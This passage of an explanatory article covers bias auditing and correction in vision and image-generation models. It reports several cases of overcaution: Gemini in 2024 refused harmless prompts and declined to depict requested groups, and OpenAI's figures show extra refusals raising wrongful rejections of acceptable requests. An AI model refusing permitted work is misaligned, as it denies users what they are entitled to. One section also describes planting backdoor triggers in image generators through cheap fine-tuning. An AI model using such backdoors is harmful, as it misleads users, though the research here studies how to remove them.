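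Some auditors use skin tone instead, usually measured on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023) explains that the scale took account of hair, eyes and past sunburn as well as skin. It had four types at first, and its developers added the two darkest later. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist and a co-author of the paper, designed a ten-tone scale that covers a broader range and describes only how skin looks.

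Annotators find it harder to tell ten skin tones apart than six. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators used the ten-tone Monk scale to label 1,000 people from photographs taken in everyday conditions. They chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. This agreement is high enough to compare light skin with dark skin, but too low to compare adjacent tones such as 4 and 5.

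Where annotators live may affect how they label skin tone. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same faces. Their labels differed significantly by country for three pictures, and in the published examples the Indian photographers chose lighter tones. Three differences among dozens of comparisons could be chance, but the researchers also found systematic regional differences in a larger study with online workers.

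Labelling people by skin tone instead of race doesn't remove race from an audit. According to *Skin Deep* (2023), annotators agree more when they see a face than when they see only a patch of skin. The face gives them more information, but this includes an impression of the person's race, and Schumann and colleagues cite evidence that this impression changes the skin tone people perceive. Kärkkäinen and Joo object, conversely, that skin colour leaves too much out. In their data, it could not distinguish East Asian faces from white ones.

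Gender is also hard to label in ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues had three workers label each of 28,315 people in COCO. The resulting gender label was "unsure" for 26.6% of them, and the workers reached no consensus on another 2.2%. They reached no consensus on skin type for 15.4%, and merging the six types into "lighter" and "darker" only reduced this to 13.9%. Workers disagreed about gender most often when labelling children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. An audit that drops the disputed cases will therefore drop many of the people a classifier is most likely to misclassify.

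### A benchmark built on consent

Auditors can ask people to describe themselves instead of guessing their characteristics. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and were paid a median of 12 times the local minimum wage.

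People pictured in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures as far as it can. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) prohibits users from trying to identify anyone. Users may train models on the pictures only to detect or reduce bias.

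Xiang and colleagues tested two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2. When CLIP could choose between gendered and neutral labels, it gave a neutral one to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she", as if men were the default. When asked about people's jobs, BLIP-2 sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". The researchers also asked it what crimes people had committed, a question with no proper answer. It gave toxic replies more often for people with African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin.

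Software that detects whether a person is in a picture worked better for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but better for people with lighter skin on FACET, a dataset from Meta. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the variation to how much of the body was visible. When they compared only pictures that showed most of the body, skin tone made no significant difference. An auditor who had used only one of the datasets would have reported a racial bias.

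Sony's FHIBE benchmark is small for its price. Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting images and about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and the data platform. Dividing the people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together produces 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine pictures. By the rule of three, finding no failures across the whole benchmark would rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,400.

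Sony's image dataset is not representative of the world's population. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas, and required participants to pass an English test.

Paying people also attracted fraud. Sony removed 3,848 pictures because it suspected that the person who sent them wasn't the person in them. When it checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand, it found pictures of 14 of them elsewhere online and removed those too. If the unchecked participants were similar, about 3.5% of them may be people who never agreed to have their pictures used.

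### Who judges the harm

Even if an audit labels people perfectly, someone has to decide which outputs are harmful. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability specialists to write two sets of guidelines, one for pictures of people who are blind or have low vision and one for pictures of people with dwarfism. The first covers errors such as blindfolds and misused canes. The second covers adults drawn as children or fantasy characters, and pictures that show no one with dwarfism even though the prompt was about them.

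Researchers ran three image generators on prompts about everyday life written by community members, 400 for blind people and 400 for people with dwarfism. Existing safety detectors flagged none of the 2,400 pictures. Specialists judged that 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of the pictures of people with dwarfism were harmful.

Specialists judging a sample of 100 pictures agreed almost perfectly on dwarfism (a kappa of 0.97) and moderately to well on blindness (0.65). After that, one specialist judged each picture. Xu and colleagues involved community members only in checking the guidelines, to spare them from looking at hundreds of insulting pictures. The study therefore shows that specialists apply a stricter and more specific standard than the detectors do, but not how many blind people or people with dwarfism would object to a given picture.

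An audit that relies on raters from outside the targeted group can underestimate or overestimate harm. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which studied online text, compared ratings by members of the targeted group with ratings by other people. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asians did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

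Human judgement is slow, so auditors increasingly have one model judge another's pictures. Xu and colleagues gave ten general-purpose models the written guidelines and scored them with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged pictures that really are harmful) and recall *R* (the share of harmful pictures that get flagged):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Random guessing would have scored 0.32 for blindness and about 0.37 for dwarfism. GPT-5 scored 0.00 on both, so it identified almost none of the harmful pictures even when given the rules. GPT-4o scored 0.35 and 0.19. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

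Breaking the guidelines into yes-or-no questions helped a great deal with dwarfism, where GPT-4o scored 0.78. For blindness, no model scored above 0.50 with any method that did not change its weights. A decent score also did not guarantee consistent reasoning. After seeing a few examples, the small model LLaVA-7b nearly matched GPT-4o on blindness, but its verdicts agreed with its own stated reasons only 13% of the time.

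A model judge may also share the bias it is supposed to detect, as CLIP may when it compares Stable Diffusion's pictures. Rare harms are another problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures and screens 100,000 pictures, one of which is demeaning, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and may still miss the demeaning picture. The number of flags would therefore be a poor estimate of the number of demeaning pictures. Screening is still a sensible way to find candidates, because people can check 1,000 pictures much faster than 100,000.

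### What outsiders can see

Outside auditors can send pictures or prompts to a commercial system and count its outputs. This is enough for incidence, performance and perturbation tests, and for comparing outputs between groups. Some image generators also return their rewritten version of the prompt, which made the WORLDVIEW audit possible. But outsiders can't compare a system's outputs with its training data or examine its internals unless the company provides access. This is one reason so much of the evidence concerns CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download.

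Outsiders also can't see which labels a company has blocked, so a system can look better than it is. Anyone who tested Google Photos only on pictures of people would have found no gorilla labels and missed that Google had blocked the label.

Companies can change a product within days, as Google did with Vision's "gun" label, so an audit describes one version on one date. Outsiders also cannot learn how many users see a bad output, since that depends on private photographs and usage records.

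Employees can see all of this, but they still need test images. Xiang and colleagues list the options for someone who wants to check a model for bias: use public datasets that carry legal or ethical risks, small datasets collected with consent, private datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, or withdrawn datasets that still circulate as copies, or decide not to check.

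## Corrections and what each one costs

Developers can try to correct bias at every stage of an image system, from collecting the data to checking the finished picture. A change to the data affects everything a model learns, but developers have to retrain a model to test it. A change to the prompt or the output takes effect immediately but leaves the model's associations in place. Any of these corrections can cause a new problem. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of a dataset, for example, it removed more images of women than of men.

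### Filtering and reweighting the training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, after using classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. To check the filters, it trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered one. The filtered model produced less explicit content. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", but the filtered model drew almost only men.

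OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training images cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the gap arose because web pictures show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased. It had set the filters to catch nearly every picture that broke its rules, so they removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

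These percentages look too small to explain the missing women alone. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined total to about 48%. Perhaps the losses were concentrated in certain kinds of picture, or the model amplified the change. OpenAI published no counts for "a ceo" that could be used to test these explanations.

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. The real procedure didn't require anyone to list the affected groups:

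1. Train a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one.
2. Turn its guess into a weight, *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the picture came from the full dataset.
3. Multiply the picture's influence on training by that weight.

A picture with a *p* of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, because pictures like it are four times as common in the full dataset as in the filtered one. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the filtered model's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's.

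This corrects only the bias that the filters added. The unfiltered model also depicted chief executives mostly as men, and OpenAI left that bias for later work. For the next model, OpenAI used less selective filters. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against depicting women. But the model is also trained on more sexual images, so later safeguards have more to catch.

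### Changing the label set

The easiest way to correct a system that labels pictures is to delete a label. Google removed "gorilla", and ImageNet's team removed most of its person categories. The effect depends on how the system chooses labels. Deleting "gorilla" doesn't change the other labels if the system outputs every label that scores high enough. But a zero-shot classifier that has to choose one label will give the picture the next best, which could be "chimpanzee".

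Adding a label can work better. In OpenAI's test of CLIP, adding "child" removed most of the insulting labels from pictures of young children but did almost nothing for adults. A new label mainly helps the people it fits, so the developer has to notice who is missing from the list. This is harder with a model like CLIP, because users write their own lists and the developer never sees most of those lists.

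### Editing a model's internal representations

One can think of CLIP's list of numbers for a picture or phrase as an arrow. If the difference between "man" and "woman" corresponds to one direction, a program can remove that direction from every arrow. With **u** as the gender direction (length 1) and **v** as the original arrow, the simplest version is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u**)**u**

The product **v** · **u** measures how far the arrow points along the gender direction, and the subtraction removes exactly that amount. The method needs no retraining.

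An, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared a method of this kind with their own, DebiasLens, in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They used CLIP to search a balanced set of faces with neutral phrases and measured gender skew in the top 1,000 results. Skew is usually the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger group's share to its share in an even split. They multiply it by 100, so 0 means an even split and 34 means that about 70% of the results show one gender.

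| Search phrases about | Unedited CLIP | Gender direction removed | DebiasLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 22.9 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| Occupations | 33.7 | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Activities | 19.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Stereotypes | 33.8 | 52.0 | 8.1 |

Removing a gender direction made two of the four kinds of search more biased. One likely reason is that gender isn't confined to a single direction, so a word like "nurse" stays linked to women through everything else the model associates with both.

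DebiasLens looks for smaller pieces:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's list as a list eight times longer. Only a few entries, called neurons, are active at once, so each tends to stand for something recognisable.
2. Run it on examples labelled by group, and find neurons that are active for at least 90% of one group but don't reach that level for any other.
3. Set the strongest of these neurons to zero and convert the result back into CLIP's format.
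4. Blend it with the original. The blending strength α runs from 0 (unedited) to 1 (fully edited), and An and colleagues chose 0.6.

The cost appears as α rises. These are the results when they edited CLIP's image network:

| α | Accuracy on ten object categories | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 18.8 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 14.2 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 10.6 |

Removing the last 3.6 points of skew lowered accuracy by 38 points. Accuracy fell by only two points at strength 0.6, but the ten categories are easy ones, and a harder test would probably show a larger drop. When An and colleagues edited the text network instead, full strength gave lower accuracy than 0.6 and more skew, which rose back from 7.1 to 13.2.

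They also switched off random neurons as a control. At full strength, this left a gender skew of 10.6, compared with 10.5 when they switched off the gender neurons. So in the image network, nearly all the improvement in gender bias came from passing pictures through the autoencoder, not from targeting the right neurons. Targeting did matter for race, where skew was 43.5 with the race neurons off and 57.6 with random ones off. But switching off the age neurons at full strength raised racial skew to 63.0, and a developer who measured only age bias would have missed that increase and judged the edit a success.

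The method also worked on InternVL2, a model that answers questions. The rate at which its answers differed significantly between men and women fell by 40–50%, while its average score on general tests dropped by 4 to 10. The autoencoder learns without group labels, but step 2 needs them, so the edit can only reduce bias between categories that someone has already sorted the faces into.

### Fine-tuning a generator

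Fine-tuning is a little further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias it targets as how often a feature appears for a prompt minus how often it should appear, so someone has to supply the desired frequency.

They made that easy by planting the biases themselves. An attacker can fine-tune a generator so that two ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", together produce a bald man in a red tie. Such an attack costs an estimated $10–15, and users may trigger it by accident. Cai and colleagues built 17 poisoned models, with planted features that included hats, hairstyles and a Nike T-shirt, and then tried to cure them:

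1. Generate a few pictures from a suspect prompt, and have a vision-language model list the features that appear too often.
2. Have the same model suggest alternatives, such as a surgical cap for a doctor who keeps appearing in a bandana.
3. Fine-tune the generator for 500 steps. In every third step, use CLIP's scores to reward the alternatives and penalise the planted feature. In the others, train on ordinary pictures so that the generator keeps its skills.

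The detector was 91.6% accurate, and the share of pictures with the planted features fell from about 90% to almost zero. Cai and colleagues report that picture quality stayed about the same.

This probably would not carry over to the biases a model picks up from the web. The procedure flags a feature only if its share exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points. If half of all judges should be men, a generator that drew every judge as a man would exceed the target by only 50 points and would not be flagged. The reward also sets no point at which the correction should stop. Removing the Nike shirt completely does no harm, but an equally effective penalty on male judges would leave no male judges in the images.

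An and colleagues cite research on ordinary gender bias in models that answer questions. A light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters, gave the best balance between reducing bias and preserving general ability. Deleting the parameters most responsible for bias also reduced it, but badly damaged the models' other skills.

Companies rarely publish comparable results for their generators, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the generator built into GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person".

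| Pictures of individuals | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

The two systems differ in too many ways to credit these figures to any one method. The last two rows are the most informative because a generator could have a perfectly even total while always drawing doctors as men and nurses as women. For 54% of OpenAI's prompts, GPT-4o drew the same gender all 20 times. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to later training. In Balestri's later test of GPT Image 1.5, nearly all the faces came out white. That test used different prompts and a different classifier, but it gives no sign that the improvement continued.

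### Adding words to the prompt

In July 2022 OpenAI took a much quicker route with DALL-E 2. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced, but did not explain, a new technique for prompts like "firefighter" that gave no race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after OpenAI applied the technique. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

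Within days, users worked out that DALL-E 2 was evidently adding words to the end of their prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". Because the prompts were unfinished, the added words appeared on the signs. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022).

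Offert and Phan (2022) remarked in *A Sign That Spells* that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user." Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the correction a sticking plaster. Both are right that the model's associations did not change. But someone who asks for a doctor and now sees women and Black doctors still benefits, and no other remedy lets a company choose its target so exactly or change it so quickly.

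The technique also has practical weaknesses. It works only if the model follows the added word, and Stable Diffusion often drew poor people with dark skin even when the prompt specified a white person. It can also correct only the prompts it is applied to. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) examined 50 DALL-E 2 pictures of "person". Men made up 70%, white people at least 70%, and nobody was East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. Words chosen in proportion to the world's population would almost certainly have produced some East Asian people in 50 tries, so unless the pictures predate the change, the technique wasn't being applied to that prompt.

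The most serious weakness is that a program which adds words has to know when to leave a prompt alone.

### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within three weeks users had posted generated pictures of America's Founding Fathers as Black men, a woman as Pope and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. Gemini also often failed to produce pictures of white people when users requested them. Google then disabled Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

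Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it misread as sensitive.

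Raghavan didn't say what the tuning involved. *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, an essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, infers from the pictures that Gemini rewrote prompts as DALL-E 2 had, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know for certain. Google co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, 2024). Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, 2024).

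The soldier and the refusals are different failures. The soldier resulted from applying a rule for open-ended requests to a request with a historically fixed answer. In the refusals, the system would not depict a group that the user had named. Katzman and colleagues would be unlikely to count the refusals as erasure, since on their account erasure adds to a group's marginalisation, and a few refused prompts don't marginalise white people. The refusals were still wrong by Raghavan's own standard, that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

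Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, first accused Google of timidly inventing "entirely new realities" to avoid bad press. After users posted Gemini's written answers, including one that left open whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, he concluded that Google now thought it should tell people what to believe. He urged the company to remove the employees responsible and the managers who had allowed it, up to and including Pichai. Thompson also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who argued more narrowly that Google should have foreseen the problem because asking for Vikings or ice-hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case".

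Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, replied in Time that Google had neglected the lessons of AI ethics. One of those lessons is to list a product's foreseeable uses and design for each. Google had foreseen that showing too many white people in everyday scenes would be a public-relations disaster, but it had not foreseen requests for historical pictures, so it treated every prompt the same way. The Australian essay likewise blames brittle engineering and calls talk of a "woke" plot paranoid.

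Thompson's complaint about history is correct, and Google conceded it. His claim about a political programme has weaker support, because users post the strangest answers they get. It has some basis, since Brin said that the model "leans left in many cases", though he added that Google didn't know why or intend it, and that other companies' models do the same. Mitchell's account explains the pictures without assuming a plot, and it agrees with Silver's about what went wrong. But the values of a company's employees also affect which mistakes it thinks to guard against. Google had evidently worried about showing too few Black people, but not enough about refusing to show white people.

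Google restored image generation of people in Gemini in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red teaming, but contains no test results. It also rules out photorealistic images of identifiable people and depictions of minors.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that cites a model which changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies it as Gemini. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It defines language models by their written responses, so a separate image generator may fall outside it,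 even though pictures were the leading example. The order also allows ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, so a company that displayed its rewritten prompts might comply where one that hid them would not.

Developers can test for Gemini's mistake. In 2025 OpenAI ran prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected no variety, and checked whether the people depicted matched that expectation. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. GPT-4o also drew a wider range of people for open prompts, so accuracy and variety don't have to conflict. However, one of the test prompts was "A stereotypical Indian person", and OpenAI counted any variety there as an error too.

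### Filtering and refusing outputs

The last remedy is to block the request or the finished picture. In 2025 tests, OpenAI measured the drawbacks of blocking by rerunning thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get forbidden pictures out of GPT-4o. It reran them first with filters on prompts and pictures, then with the chat model also allowed to refuse.

| GPT-4o image generation | No forbidden output | No wrongful refusal |
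|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Filters and refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |

Refusals prevented some violations but also raised the rate at which the system turned down acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble normal use, the share of acceptable requests it fulfilled fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The added refusals affect people whose requests look suspicious, who may include a history teacher who needs a picture of a Nazi rally.

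OpenAI now publishes more about blocking forbidden pictures and less about who appears in the pictures its systems make. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that in the standard mode, 22.0% of pictures made from deliberately provocative prompts broke the rules. A check on the prompt would have caught 77.2% of these, a check on the picture 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. In the slower "thinking" mode, which turns many bad requests into harmless ones, 6.7% of pictures broke the rules, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, 87.5%. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI adds results by category, and a forbidden picture got through for 0.36% of the prompts about hate.

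That is far below the rate at which Chu and colleagues got hateful pictures from GPT Image 2. They used different prompts and their own definition of hatred, whereas OpenAI's grader applied OpenAI's policy, and a filter can't be stricter than the policy it enforces.

Neither of OpenAI's 2026 cards reports wrongful refusals or repeats the 2025 tests of gender, race and skin tone. OpenAI may still run those tests, but anyone outside the company who wants to know whether its newest generator draws women as doctors has to generate pictures and count them.

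### When remedies conflict

Better methods might solve some side effects, but Katzman and colleagues describe conflicts that would remain even if every method worked perfectly, because preventing one harm causes another. They argue from examples and don't measure how often these conflicts occur.

Deleting the labels for social groups is the simplest way to stop a tagger from treating race or gender as a visible fact. It can also protect people, since a group that software doesn't name is harder to single out for surveillance or violence. But it conflicts with the simplest way to prevent erasure, which is to include those labels and apply them correctly, such as by tagging the suffragist march with the word "women".

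The same problem arises with labels for objects. A developer who worries that a tagger will label the wrong candlestick "menorah" can remove the label, but then the tagger can't label real menorahs either. Filters can also exclude whole communities. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.

Making a tagger apply tags at equal rates across groups can correct a bias, but it can also hide a real difference. Suppose a tagger describes white football players as happy more often than Black ones. If the software caused the difference, forcing the rates to match would be an improvement. But in a news archive, photographs of Black Americans may show protests against police violence more often than photographs of white Americans do. To equalise the rates for "protest", the tagger would have to leave the tag off some pictures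 of protests or add it to pictures of something else. Katzman and colleagues count this as erasure too, because it denies that belonging to a group affects what happens to people.

### A photo album and a description for a blind reader

Katzman and colleagues suggest that the decision to remove risky words from an image tagger should depend on how the tagger will be used. Developers of a tagger for social media might remove them, while developers of one for blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes getting it wrong.

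The choice resembles a bet. Let *p* be the chance that a label is right, *B* the benefit if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Showing the label is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

The label "gorilla" adds little to a photo album, because the owner can see the pictures, remembers the zoo and can scroll to the right day. If labelling a person a gorilla is 10,000 times as bad as finding the animal is good (an invented figure), the software should apply the label only when it is more than 99.99% likely to be right. Few programs are that reliable on every user's photographs, so blocking the word is sensible.

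A blind person reading a zoo's website may have only the description, and "A large animal behind glass" leaves out which animal it is. If the word is worth 100 times as much to this reader as to the album's owner, and the harm is the same, the threshold drops to about 99%. But the harm may be greater, because a blind person may believe and repeat an absurd label that a sighted person would reject at once. That would increase *H* and raise the threshold again.

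Unlike a folder, a description can express doubt. "Possibly a gorilla" or "a person who appears to be a woman" keeps most of the benefit and does less damage when it is wrong. The *p* in the formula must also be the actual probability of being right, measured on pictures like the user's and separately for each group. CLIP's percentages are not such probabilities.

### Involving the people described

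The formula can't determine *H*. The people a label describes usually know better than an engineer how much it hurts, which is the best argument for involving them. They also find failures that nobody else looks for, as the students in *Going PLACES* did when they noticed rude gestures and broken religious rules.

Mitchell argues that a team needs such knowledge before launch, when it lists who will use a product and how, including people who will misuse it. She also thinks companies give experts in this work too little power, and guesses that this is what happened with Gemini. She has a personal stake in the matter, because she lost her job at Google in a dispute over similar warnings. But her guess fits the facts, since anyone who had typed "Founding Fathers" would have found the problem within a minute. A company in that situation needs someone who can delay the release.

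Taking part is unpleasant because people have to look for insults to their own group, and many of the students in Phagwara turned to a counsellor. A panel of volunteers is also too small to find very rare errors.

Members of a community also disagree with each other, as they did over pictures of Dalit protests, and those a company can most easily reach may not speak for the rest. Consulting more people would reveal more of these disagreements, and the company would still have to decide what its software draws by default.
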